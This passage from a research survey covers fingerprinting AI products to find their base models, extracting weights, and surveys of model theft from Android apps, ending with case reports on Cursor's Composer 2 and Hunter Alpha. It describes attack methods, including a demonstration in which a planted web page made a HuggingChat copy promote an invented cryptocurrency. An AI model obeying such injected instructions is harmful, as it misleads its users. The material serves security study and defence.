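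Products often have much longer instructions, and some refuse to discuss anything outside their subject, so a medical assistant may not answer a question about programming. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) therefore generates questions on the product's own subject and compares the product's answers with those of each candidate model. It also has the candidates continue the product's answers and respond to follow-up questions about them.

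This works because models tend to assign higher probability to text in their own style. In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues collected 50 replies from each of four small models and measured the probability that each model assigned to them. Each model generally gave its own replies the highest probability, even though the replies were generated with a system prompt and settings that the attacker would not know.

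In tests with 27 candidate models and 18 system prompts, AdaptPrint ranked the correct model first 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points more often than the baseline method did. It ranked the correct model in the top five 92.1% of the time. An attacker who wants the weights can work from a list of five, because downloading all five takes little effort.

Some methods identify a model without asking it anything. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) calls fingerprinting active when the investigator chooses the questions and passive when the investigator can only observe the model's output. Its own technique is passive and "blind", because it uses only the effects of the model's actions on other computers, not its text. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) identifies models from their network traffic. Accuracy was 98.5% with five candidate models and 92% with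 20, so someone who can monitor a customer's connection might not need an account with the service.

### Recognising a model after fine-tuning

Most of these experiments used models as their makers released them. Fine-tuning changes a model's answers, which makes the base harder to recognise. Pasquini and colleagues compared the signatures of five fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the original's. A version altered to stop refusing harmful requests was closest to the original, since it still answered most other questions as before. UltraMedical, a version trained on medical data, differed most, and its answers named OpenAI as its developer. The researchers measured only how much the signatures differed, so their comparison doesn't show how often LLMmap would still have identified the base.

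Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, designed their method, ZeroPrint, to detect whether one model derives from another. It measures how a model's answers change when someone slightly changes the question:

1. ZeroPrint takes two unfinished pieces of code and asks the model to complete them.
2. It makes four altered versions of each request by replacing three words with words of similar meaning.
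3. It sends each of the ten requests 20 times, which takes 200 queries, and converts the requests and replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
4. It estimates a matrix *J* such that change in reply ≈ *J* × change in request. This matrix is the model's fingerprint.
5. It calculates the correlation between the product's fingerprint and the suspected base model's.

Shao and colleagues justify this with a proof that such changes contain more information about a model's weights than the answers do. The experimental results matter more, because the proof covers a single unit of a neural network and relies on an approximation, so it is only a loose argument about a model with billions of weights.

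The table compares ZeroPrint with other methods on 149 models derived from seven base models. The collection includes fine-tuned, merged and quantized models, models with various system prompts, and deliberately disguised models. All the methods were limited to 200 queries except REEF, which examines the inside of the model. TRAP looks for a string of text that makes one particular model give a chosen answer, and Model Equality Testing checks whether two sets of replies could come from the same model. The AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen related pair of models than to an unrelated pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

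| Method | AUC | Related pairs found with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.661 | 32.9% |
| TRAP | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| REEF (needs access to the model's internals) | 0.896 | 63.4% |

The figures combine all kinds of modification, so they don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but they show that tracing a modified model to its base is much harder than recognising an unmodified one. ZeroPrint misses nearly two-thirds of related pairs when it keeps false alarms to 1%. Increasing the number of altered versions of each request from four to 14 raised its AUC to 0.778, but would take 600 queries.

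Even a positive result can be weak evidence. If a test finds 36.6% of related pairs with a 1% false alarm rate, a positive result multiplies the odds of a relationship by 36.6. If an attacker starts with a 1 in 18 chance that a product descends from Qwen, which is roughly Qwen's share of public models, a positive result raises the chance to 68%. If the starting chance for a base model is 1 in 100, a positive result raises it to only 27%.

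Models can also give similar answers without sharing weights, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. Parikh therefore warns that two models can be each other's closest match even if neither derives from the other.

### How many weights the base supplies

If the attacker does find the right base, the number of weights still missing depends on how the developer adapted it. LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, leaves each original matrix of weights *W*₀ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

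*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

Suppose *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so it contains 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as *W*₀. The developer chooses the rank:

| What the developer trained | Unknown numbers | Compared with *W*₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter of rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% |
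| Adapter of rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| Adapter of rank 64 | 524,288 | 3.13% |
| The whole matrix | 16,777,216 | 100% |

A developer may add *BA* to *W*₀ once and store only the result. Nearly every number in the stored matrix will then differ from its published value, even though only 131,072 numbers determine the differences. Subtracting *W*₀ from the stored matrix would reveal the adapter, because the difference would have a rank of only 16. Someone who only compared the two files number by number might wrongly conclude that the developer had retrained the whole matrix.

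Frozen layers are simpler because the product contains exact copies of them, but a network's layers can differ greatly in size. In the VGG16 example used to explain DeepRecon, the developer froze 13 of the 16 layers. Those 13 contain only about 14.7 million of the network's 138.4 million weights, so an attacker who downloads the base model would have exact copies of about 11% of the weights. The first of the three trained layers alone has about 103 million.

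After full fine-tuning, the base model only approximates the product's model, and how closely depends on how far the training moved the weights. An attacker can't measure that change without the product's weights. An attacker who runs the base model would get its original behaviour, without anything the developer trained into the product.

### Why the missing weights can matter most

Competitors can already download a public base model, so learning which one a product uses tells them only that it suited that product. The developer's private data and training affect only the weights that the developer changed.

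For example, suppose a manufacturer builds an image classifier by using a frozen public network to turn each photograph of a machine part into 4,096 numbers, then training one new layer to sort the parts into ten kinds of defect. The new layer has 4,096 × 10 weights and ten biases, or 40,970 parameters in all. Without these parameters, the attacker has a network that can convert a photograph into numbers but can't classify the defect.

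The attacker could use the product's answers to train a replacement for the missing part. Starting from the correct base should make this easier, because the replacement has to learn only the developer's changes, but the result would still be an imitation. Some of the product's value may lie outside the model, for instance in a private collection of documents that the product searches.

### Preparing an attack on the public copy

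An attacker who wants to manipulate a product may not need the missing weights. Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated this on their own copy of HuggingChat, an open-source chatbot that can search the web. They gave it Microsoft's Phi-3-mini model and a randomly chosen system prompt. The attack had three stages:

1. LLMmap asked its eight questions and correctly identified the model.
2. The researchers downloaded the model and used its weights to construct a piece of text that makes it follow instructions hidden in a document.
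3. They put this text on a simulated web page with an instruction to promote an invented cryptocurrency. When a user's search retrieved the page, the chatbot recommended the currency.

The attacker did nearly all the work on the downloaded copy, where the product's operator couldn't see it. If the product had used a closed model, the attacker could have practised through that model's own paid service instead. The demonstration is a single success with an unmodified model, so it doesn't show how often the attack would work on a fine-tuned model, or how much worse a general-purpose attack would have done.

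Frozen layers make a similar attack possible on image classifiers. Suppose a product computes *g*(*h*(*x*)), where *x* is the picture, *h* is the frozen public part and *g* is the developer's private part. An attacker who knows *h* but not *g* can alter *x* slightly until *h*(*x*) is almost the same as *h*(*t*) for some other picture *t*. *g* then receives almost the same numbers for both pictures and will probably give them the same label.

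Fine-tuning *h* makes the attack harder, because the public copy no longer predicts exactly what the product computes. The attack may still work if the changes are small. NeuroScope's experiment with NXP's image model suggests that even a probable match can help an attacker.

### Hiding part of a model in secure hardware

Knowing the base model can also weaken a defence for models that run on a customer's device. A secure enclave protects whatever is inside it, but running a whole model there can be slow, so a developer might put only some layers in the enclave and leave the rest in ordinary memory, where an attacker can read them.

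If the layers inside the enclave are unchanged copies of a public model's layers, the enclave protects nothing secret, because the attacker can download them. If the developer fine-tuned every layer, the attacker can copy the layers outside the enclave exactly and use the base model's versions of the rest as a starting point. Training on the product's answers might then make up for some of the difference between the base layers and the fine-tuned ones. The number of weights in the enclave is therefore a poor measure of how well it protects the model.

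It makes more sense to hide the weights that the developer trained. An adapter is small enough for this, and the public base can run outside. But the two parts have to exchange intermediate results, which can give the adapter away. If the attacker sees the numbers *x* that go into the enclave and the numbers *y* = *BAx* that come out, each pair provides 4,096 equations about *BA*. With 4,096 independent inputs, the attacker can write them as the columns of a matrix *X*, write the outputs as the columns of *Y*, and calculate

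*BA* = *YX*⁻¹.

Rounding would make the result slightly inexact. A language model processes every token of a prompt, so a few long prompts might supply enough inputs. To prevent this, the developer would have to disguise the numbers that pass between the enclave and the rest of the device, or run more of the model inside the enclave.

### Recovering weights directly from answers

An attacker without access to the device has much less information to work with. Identifying one of 94 equally likely models takes log2(94) ≈ 6.6 bits, so a few dozen words can be enough. An adapter contains far more information. If the developer adds rank-16 adapters to 128 matrices of the size described above, they contain 128 × 131,072 = 16,777,216 numbers, as many as one full matrix. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up 268 million bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can convey at most 17 bits, so if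 the adapter's bits were random, an attacker would need at least 16 million tokens of replies to recover them. The real number would be much higher because most tokens are predictable.

A service that also returns numerical scores for the possible tokens reveals far more. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used such scores in *Stealing part of a production language model* (2024) to recover the final projection layer of a commercial model. This layer turns the model's last internal values, *h*, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

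*z* = *Ph*

Suppose there are 100,000 tokens and 4,096 internal values. Each reply comes with a list of 100,000 scores, but every list is a combination of the same 4,096 columns of *P*. The attacker collects lists until each new one is a combination of the earlier ones. The number of independent lists is the model's internal width. The lists also determine *P*, except for an unknown 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that could have mixed its columns.

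In this example, *P* has 409.6 million numbers, or about 5% of a model with eight billion weights. The attack recovers none of the earlier layers, so the attacker couldn't run the model. Downloading a known base gives an attacker far more, but the attack through scores also works on a completely private model.

The two approaches can also support each other. If a product's developer left the base model's final layer unchanged, the scores should fit the published *P* exactly, apart from rounding. A match would be much stronger evidence that the product was built on that model than a similar writing style.

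A provider can prevent this attack by returning only text. If it also returns the few highest scores, it may need to restrict customers' ability to raise the score of a token of their choice, because they could otherwise bring each token into the visible list in turn.

### Detecting the questions

A provider could try to recognise an attacker's questions and answer them differently. Pasquini and colleagues tested a filter that replaces replies containing a model's or company's name, or typical refusal phrases, with a fixed sentence or another model's answer. LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half, and it fell further with the other model's answers than with the fixed sentence.

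However, an attacker can choose different questions. The researchers restored comparable accuracy by replacing the questions that triggered the filter. They also reached about 90% accuracy with 30 random requests from a collection of everyday tasks, such as recommending a film. Blocking such requests would make a chatbot useless. Even when used only against the original questions, the filter interferes with honest refusals and with ordinary replies that mention a company.

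*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a hosting provider can detect test inputs meant to reveal changes to an image classifier, rather than to identify it. Researchers have designed such inputs since at least 2019. A company gives its model to the provider and later sends sensitive test pictures, whose labels are likely to change if the model has been altered even slightly. A dishonest provider who recognises the pictures can answer them with the original model and give everyone else the altered one.

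Hoque and colleagues proved that this sensitivity helps the provider. If test pictures change their labels more often than ordinary ones by a proportion Δ, some detector can tell the two kinds apart with an average accuracy of at least (1 + Δ) / 2. For the most sensitive of five methods, Δ was 0.423, which gives a minimum of 71.1%. Practical detectors also used other traces and did much better. When the provider knew which method the company used, the detectors caught 96.1% to 100% of the test pictures and wrongly flagged 0% to 4.8% of ordinary ones. They were less reliable with an unfamiliar method, catching at least 98% of the pictures from three of the methods but only 54.4% and 65.7% from the other two.

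Ordinary pictures worked better for checking a provider who filters queries. To observe ten changed labels with 95% probability, the company needed 221 ordinary pictures, compared with at least 2,589 specially designed ones when the provider knew the method. The results don't transfer directly to chatbots, but they fit what Pasquini and colleagues found with everyday requests. Unusual questions may reveal more about a model, but they are also easier to detect.

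Detection takes little computing, because Hoque and colleagues' detectors need only the results of one normal prediction and a simple classifier. False alarms can be a bigger problem. A detector trained on all five methods wrongly flagged 3.3% of ordinary pictures. A dishonest host loses little by giving the customers who sent those pictures the original model's answer. But a chatbot that responded to suspected attackers with a refusal, or with another model's answer, would give many honest customers worse service.

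Query limits, which can hinder someone trying to identify the software stack, are even less useful against someone trying to identify the base model. LLMmap needs only eight questions, and many real conversations are longer than that. Parikh's forty one-word questions would stand out if asked in quick succession, but an attacker could spread them over several days.

Another option is to reword the customer's request before the model sees it. In the experiments with network traffic, this reduced identification accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. It may do less against ZeroPrint. When Shao and colleagues had a small model paraphrase the requests, the fingerprints still had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.91 with the originals. They don't report the correlation between unrelated models in this test, so it is hard to tell how much the paraphrasing helped.

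A distinctive system prompt is probably the easiest defence to add, since most products need a system prompt anyway. Parikh cites an experiment in which one sentence about tone in the system prompt reduced the detection of copied models from 0.978 to 0.547 when the replies were short and structured. The effect probably depends on the attacker's method. AdaptPrint still identified the right model four times out of five with 18 different system prompts, because it starts from the answers the product gives.

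## Surveys of mobile apps and exposed servers

Everyone who installs a phone app with a model inside it receives a copy of the model, so an attacker doesn't have to query it. The app also contains the framework that runs the model, and frameworks are easy to recognise. Researchers have searched hundreds of thousands of Android apps automatically by looking for these frameworks. They found models in only a small percentage of the apps, but most of those models had little protection, and many were public models that the developer had changed slightly or not at all.

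### From the framework to the model file

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, developed the basic method that later surveys follow. It has two steps:

1. The researchers unpack the app and search its compiled libraries for text that a particular framework always contains, such as the name of one of its functions. They did this for 16 frameworks, and also searched for general terms such as "neural network" to catch developers who had written their own software.
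2. They look through the app's data files for models in the formats that those frameworks use, and try to read each one.

A researcher who identifies the framework knows which kind of file to look for and how to read it, and can therefore find the weights without searching for the base model.

Xu and colleagues collected the 500 most popular free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories, 16,500 in all, in June 2018 and again in September. The number that used deep learning rose from 166 to 211. The 211 made up only 1.3% of the apps but 11.9% of the downloads. The most common frameworks were TensorFlow (51 apps), its phone version TensorFlow Lite (31), and ncnn (28), from the Chinese company Tencent. Another 34 apps used none of the frameworks on the researchers' list.

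Finding the framework did not always lead to a model. Xu and colleagues extracted 176 models from only 71 of the apps. They suggest that the other apps hid their models well or downloaded them after installation. They could fully analyse only 98 of the models because the rest were encrypted or in an undocumented format.

The models had a median size of 1.6 MB, compared with about 500 MB for VGG-16. Most processed images, and the most common use was improving the look of photographs.

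### How well apps protect their models

Developers can encrypt a model file or obfuscate it, which here means removing readable text such as layer names. Obfuscation doesn't stop anyone from running a copy. Xu and colleagues checked 120 models and found that 23 (19.2%) were encrypted, counting custom file formats as encryption. Another 24 were only obfuscated, and 73 (60.8%) had neither protection. The true share of unprotected models was probably lower, because the researchers could check only the models they had found.

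Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. To recognise encrypted files, they measured each file's entropy, which shows how evenly it uses the 256 possible values of a byte:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log2 *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the file's bytes with the value *i*. If all 256 values are equally common, *H* reaches its maximum of log2(256) = 8. Good encryption makes a file look random, so its entropy is very close to 8. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues treated a file as encrypted if it scored at least 7.99 and was not an ordinary compressed file. They excluded compressed files because compression also raises entropy.

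| App store | Apps examined | Apps with models | Share of these that encrypted their models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 26% |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 59% |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 66% |
| All three | 46,753 | 1,468 | 59% |

The paper's main finding is that 602 apps, or 41%, did not protect their models at all. This average mostly reflects one Chinese store, because 77% of the apps that contained models came from it. On Google Play, about three-quarters of the apps left their models unprotected.

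Chinese developers were not necessarily more careful, since many of their apps contained the same encrypted models from specialist companies such as SenseTime, which sells face-recognition software. One SenseTime model, which checks that a camera is looking at a live person, appeared in 81 apps. When Sun and colleagues counted each model only once, the protected share was 26% in the Chinese stores and 23% on Google Play. The Google Play figure is close to the 19.2% that Xu and colleagues found there two years earlier.

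Counting every copy of every model, 4,254 of 6,522 were unprotected. The paper gives this as 77%, but it is 65%.

Encryption rates also varied by framework. More than 79% of apps using SenseTime's framework encrypted their models, compared with around 20% of those using TensorFlow or ncnn. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the encryption tools available for some frameworks. A company that sells models also has more reason to encrypt them than a developer who downloaded one for free.

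Encryption often failed to protect models, because tools like AiP read the decrypted copy in memory. Sun and colleagues used their own phones to run 82 apps whose models appeared to be encrypted, and searched the apps' memory. They started the AI feature in 29 of the apps and recovered the model from 18. The paper gives a success rate of 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%. In most of the other 53 apps, they never got as far as running the model. Some of the Chinese apps, for example, required a local phone number or bank account. These apps can't be used to judge how well encryption works, since a local attacker could have got further.

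Because apps share models, the 18 successes affected 347 apps, about 40% of those with encrypted models. The method was deliberately simple, and the researchers spent at most two hours on each app.

Extra layers of encryption did not help. One lending app encrypted each model separately, packed them into an archive and encrypted that too, but the researchers still found the decrypted models in memory. The developers of a malware detector left the model readable but encrypted the list of its more than a thousand input features, so that nobody else would know how to use it. The researchers recovered the list from memory as well.

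Sun and colleagues reported their findings to 12 major companies and heard back from five. One had not known that its models could leak, and two said they had no practical way to protect them.

### Tracing app models to public ones

A survey can also show how many of the models in apps come from public sources. For *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) collected 62,822 apps in image-related categories from Google Play and found 267 TensorFlow Lite models in 101 of them. Of the models, 182 were identical copies of ones from Google's Mobile Vision framework, which detects things like faces and barcodes.

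The researchers compared the other 85 with 91 models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public collection of trained models. They used two measures:

structural similarity = 2 × layers in common / total layers in both models

parametric similarity = longest unbroken run of layers with identical weights / layers compared

The first measure counts layers of the same type and size in the same order. A model with a public architecture could score high even if the developer trained it from scratch. The second measure compares the weights. A match is much stronger evidence that the developer started from the public copy, because two separate training runs would almost never produce the same weights. *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) gives the example of MobileNetV2, a network with 156 layers. If a developer freezes the first 154 and replaces the rest, the parametric similarity is 154/156 = 98.72%.

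This figure is a share of the layers, not of the weights, and a few trained layers can contain most of a network's weights, as in the VGG16 example. The measure can also miss a relationship if a developer stores the weights at lower precision, which changes the numbers in every layer.

Huang and colleagues found that 43 of the 85 models (50.59%) had a structural similarity above 80% to a model on TensorFlow Hub. Their introduction and conclusion give 61.18%, which would be 52 models. They may have confused two results, because 52 is also the number of models that closely resembled one from another app, not counting the 182 identical ones. Six of the 43 had a parametric similarity above 95%, so their developers had probably trained little more than the final layer.

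Huang and Chen repeated the search on 63,112 apps and found 1,345 TensorFlow Lite models in 394 of them. This time 1,120 of the models came unchanged from Google's Mobile Vision framework. Sorting the apps by what they contained gives:

| Models in the app | Apps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only Google's standard models | 280 | 71% |
| At least one fine-tuned public model | 53 | 13% |
| Other models | 61 | 15% |

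The paper reports that 46.49% of apps used fine-tuned models, but that figure excludes the 280 apps that had only Google's models. When those are included, in at least 71% of apps an attacker who extracted the models would get only what Google already gives away. Another 13% of apps contained a public model that the developer had fine-tuned. The rest may have had private models, or models from a public collection that the researchers didn't check.

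### Attacking the apps through the public copy

Finding the base model can still help an attacker who already has the product's own weights from one of these apps. Huang and Chen explain that a TensorFlow Lite file is meant for running a model, not training one, and that TensorFlow no longer includes an official tool for converting the file back. The usual white-box methods for making images that mislead a model need a trainable version. The public base model is available in that form, so the attacker can use it as a stand-in.

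Huang and colleagues tested whether knowing the base model helps an attacker fool an app, using ten fine-tuned models from real apps, all based on MobileNet. They chose ten pictures for each model and altered them with 11 standard methods. Pictures altered using the correct base model fooled the app 23% of the time on average, compared with 7% for those altered using a randomly chosen public model. The attack using a random model never worked on six of the ten apps.

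The attack worked better the more closely the app's model resembled its base. The success rate averaged 4% for the least similar model and 57% for the most similar, a skin cancer classifier. The correlation between similarity and success was 0.93, or about 0.84 without two models that are almost unchanged copies of the base, though ten models are a small sample. According to the paper's abstract, all ten apps were successfully attacked, but this means only that at least some pictures fooled each one.

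Huang and Chen improved the stand-in. They took the public base model and retrained it on a simpler task, which was to distinguish one chosen class, such as a particular traffic sign, from a class that the app's model often confused with it. They froze the same layers as the app's developer had. The experiments below used three flower classifiers that the researchers had built themselves:

| Base model of the flower classifier | Success with unmodified base | Success with retrained base |
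|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 14% | 44% |
| InceptionV3 | 4% | 22% |
| ResNet50V2 | 6% | 20% |

The attack succeeded against 38 of the 53 real apps (71.7%). The percentage is of apps rather than pictures, so it isn't comparable with the table or with the 23% in the earlier paper. Success depended mostly on information that came with the app. The attacker needed the file that lists the model's labels, and enough pictures of the right kind to retrain the base. The attack failed on apps that had no such file or that covered unusual subjects, such as prostate cancer, for which the researchers couldn't find enough pictures.

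Attackers may not need a stand-in for long. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps and rebuilt trainable versions directly from the files. They then retrained some of the models to contain a backdoor, like the one in the traffic-sign models. They generated a slightly different, almost invisible pattern for each picture instead of using the same visible mark every time.

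The backdoor worked 12.5% more often on average than an earlier method that added extra parts to the model's structure. Extracting the model is only the first and easiest part of this attack, because the attacker would still have to replace the model in the victim's copy of the app. That takes access to the device or a way to distribute an altered app.

### Using a model without extracting it

Some apps store their models in formats that only the company can read. In *DeMistify*, presented at a software engineering conference in 2024, Ren, Zuo and colleagues avoided this problem by using the app's own code to run the model in place.

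Every app with a model has a function that passes the model an input, such as a photo from the camera, and another that returns the result. DeMistify analyses the app's code to find these functions and the order in which the app calls them, then calls them with inputs the attacker chooses. Because DeMistify uses the app's own code, any licence check or decryption of the model happens as usual.

The researchers collected 427,471 popular free apps from Google Play, using installation figures from September 2021, and found models in 2,207 of them. They tested DeMistify on 1,511 of these and got meaningful results from 1,250 (82.73%). DeMistify succeeded on 88.43% of the 821 apps with custom formats. A custom format therefore protected the weights much better than it kept others from using the model.

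An attacker could use DeMistify to run a company's model without paying, or to collect unlimited answers and train an imitation on them. A company can limit queries to a model on its own server, but not to one on the attacker's phone. DeMistify doesn't recover any weights, so its success rate is not evidence that an attacker could copy 83% of the models.

Ren and colleagues also improved the first step of the search. Earlier surveys looked for a fixed list of keywords, which can miss unfamiliar frameworks and find words where there are none. One search for "rnn", the abbreviation for a type of neural network, matched the unrelated name "PatternNode". DeMistify instead uses a classifier that has learned to recognise the kinds of messages and descriptions that AI libraries contain. On 304 apps that the researchers had checked by hand, the two methods compared as follows:

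| Method | Apps with models that it missed | Apps without models that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search of Sun and colleagues | 6.5% | 13.8% |
| DeMistify | 1.4% | 1.8% |

These results suggest that about 15% of the apps a keyword search flags have no model. Sun and colleagues found only three such errors when they checked 100 flagged apps, so the true rate for their survey is uncertain. They may also have missed a larger share of apps than they reported. In their test, the search missed 30 of the 219 apps with models, or 13.7%. They reported 6.8% because they divided by all 438 apps in the test, half of which had no model.

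### Models on servers

Many apps send the user's data to a model on a server. Sun and colleagues found 1,341 apps that used remote models from Google, Amazon or Baidu and 1,468 that contained their own models; 182 apps did both. The researchers identified the remote services by the libraries that apps must include to use them. These libraries reveal the provider but give no access to the weights.

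The server may reveal more if its operator leaves it open to the internet. Inference engines such as vLLM accept requests over a network, as does Ollama, a program for running public models on one's own computer. If the operator sets no password and no firewall blocks the connection, anyone who finds the address can send a request and get a reply.

The form of a server's reply can reveal which engine it runs, because engines differ in their default messages and in how they arrange their answers. Many engines also list the models they offer, because a program using the service must name the model in its request. Unless the operator changes it, this name is often the one under which the model was published, and it may include the model's family, size and number format. An attacker can then learn from a single reply what might otherwise take dozens of carefully chosen questions.

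The name does not reliably identify the model, because an operator can choose any name and a private fine-tuned version may keep the name of its base. An attacker can question the model to check whether it behaves like the model it is named after.

Researchers can count open servers by contacting many internet addresses and recording which ones reply like an inference engine. Longer surveys can overcount, because a home computer may get a new address every few days and so appear many times in a year's total. Some of the servers may be honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to observe attackers. Scans also miss servers that require a password or sit behind a company's firewall, so they provide little information about the commercial products whose operators have taken the most care.

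Honeypots, or decoy servers, can show whether people look for open models. Requests for a decoy's list of models probably mean that someone is searching for usable servers. But a single automated scanner can send thousands of requests, and researchers who count servers send the same kind of request as criminals. Even a hostile visitor may only want free computing power and not care which model is running or where its weights came from.

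### What the counts can and can't show

The surveys of apps give very different figures for how common models are:

| Survey | Apps examined | Apps with models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, September 2018 | 16,500 | 211 | 1.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 | 1,468 | 3.1% |
| Huang and colleagues (TensorFlow Lite only) | 62,822 | 101 | 0.2% |
| Huang and Chen (TensorFlow Lite only) | 63,112 | 394 | 0.6% |
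| Ren and colleagues | 427,471 | 2,207 | 0.5% |

The differences depend more on how the researchers chose their apps and what they searched for than on the year. Popular apps are much more likely to contain models. Ren and colleagues examined the 1,000 most-installed apps by hand and found models in 5.4% of them, about ten times the share in their whole collection. A typical phone user is therefore more likely to have such an app than the table suggests.

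All five surveys, and the one by Wei and colleagues, cover only Android. Xu and colleagues chose Android because it ran on 88% of the smartphones sold in the second quarter of 2018. Apple has its own framework, Core ML, and its own system for distributing apps, so the Android figures may not apply to iPhones.

The surveys also tend to miss models that an app downloads after installation. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained an AI library but no model, and assumed that these apps fetched one later. This gap probably matters more for language models than for the small image classifiers that dominate the surveys. Even a language model with one billion weights takes up 500 MB at four bits per weight, about 300 times the median model size that Xu and colleagues found. A developer has good reason to leave a file that large out of the installation file, and a search of the installation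 file would then find only the engine.

No survey measured how often anyone steals a model. Researchers can show that a model file is easy to copy, but copying leaves no trace that they could count later. Sun and colleagues came closest to finding evidence of misuse. They found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same licence for a commercial model, and twelve companies shared one of those licences. The researchers consider illegal use likely, but a contractor who builds apps for several companies might also reuse a licence with permission. Excluding Google's standard models, Huang and colleagues found seven pairs of identical models in different apps, but couldn't tell whether one developer had copied the other or both had downloaded the same public model.

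The surveys are also a poor guide to what the exposed models were worth. Sun and colleagues estimated that a thief could save $772,040 in development costs, made up of $9,000 for labelling 750,000 pictures, $38,040 for storage and computing, and $725,000 for employing five engineers for a year. Salaries are 94% of the total, and the researchers acknowledge that the estimate is subjective. The licence prices they quote for commercial face-recognition software, $50,000 to $200,000 a year for unlimited offline use, are better evidence of what a buyer would pay. But the counts of unprotected models include both expensive models and ones that a developer made in an afternoon by retraining the last layer of MobileNet, and neither the estimate nor the licence prices apply to the second kind.

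## Case reports of products traced to their base model

People have traced some AI products to their base models even though the models run on company servers, where outsiders can't search for a model file as they can in a phone app. In the best-known case, from March 2026, a developer found the base model's name in the network traffic of the coding tool Cursor, and the company confirmed it within hours. Guesses based on a model's behaviour have been less reliable; the same month, many people mistook an anonymous Xiaomi model for one of DeepSeek's.

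### The name in Cursor's traffic

Cursor is an AI coding program from the American company Anysphere. The launch announcement for its own model, Composer 2, didn't mention that the model derived from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer named Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that displays the messages passing through it. One outgoing request contained the model's internal name, which ended in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast".

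Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning ("rl"), training that rewards a model for good results. "0317" may be a date, 17 March, and "fast" probably refers to the faster of Cursor's two variants. Financial Express reports that the name was in a reply from the server, not in a request, though it would have been equally revealing in either. VentureBeat describes the interception in more detail.

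Composer 1.5, the previous model, had blocked this kind of interception. Fynn thought the lack of a block in Composer 2 was "probably an oversight", and Cursor quickly fixed it.

A name alone is weak evidence, but Cursor and Moonshot both confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, as saying that Composer 2 "started from an open-source base". Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's statement of 20 March, saying it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. Moonshot added that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

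### A quarter of the compute

Robinson also said that only about a quarter of the computing spent on the final model came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports this as a quarter of the pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, but the words that The Indian Express quotes refer to all the computing. If the base's share is *b*, the ratio of Cursor's own training to the training of the base is

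(1 − *b*) / *b* = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

In May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which starts from the same copy of Kimi K2.5. Cursor says the additional training accounts for 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute, or about 5.7 times the compute used to train the base model (0.85 / 0.15).

These ratios don't show how many weights the products share with Kimi, because a developer can use a lot of computing to change every weight slightly, or very little to replace one layer completely. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor first trained it further on a large collection of mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which updated all the weights. Cursor also trained some extra layers from scratch to predict several tokens ahead, which speeds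 up the replies.

Someone who downloads Kimi K2.5 therefore has a starting value for almost every weight in Composer 2, but perhaps none of the final values. That leaves about a trillion unknown values. If Cursor had trained only an adapter, there might have been less than 1% of that number.

The name revealed the design of most of the network and let attackers practise on a public copy. Attacks developed that way might not transfer well to Composer 2, which has had three times as much training since Moonshot released its base. The HuggingChat demonstration used an unmodified model.

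### Hunter Alpha

Hunter Alpha raised a different question, because it was a company's own model under a false name. People wanted to know who had made it, not which public model it came from. It appeared on 11 March 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one interface. Telegraph India describes why many people suspected DeepSeek, whose next model, V4, was expected soon:

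- The listing gave Hunter Alpha one trillion weights and room for up to a million tokens of text at a time. Both figures resembled what Chinese media expected of V4.
- In tests by Reuters, the model described itself as Chinese and said that its data extended to May 2025. DeepSeek's own chatbot gave the same date.

A week later, Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, announced that Hunter Alpha was an early test version of its model MiMo-V2-Pro.

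The clues were accurate as far as anyone knows, but they did little to distinguish DeepSeek from other Chinese developers, because several companies could have built a very large Chinese model with recent training data. The comparison with V4 was even weaker evidence, since it relied on press reports about a model that nobody outside DeepSeek could test. When Reuters asked Hunter Alpha who had developed it, it replied that it knew only its name, its size and how much text it could handle.

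### Ox Alpha and its tokenizer

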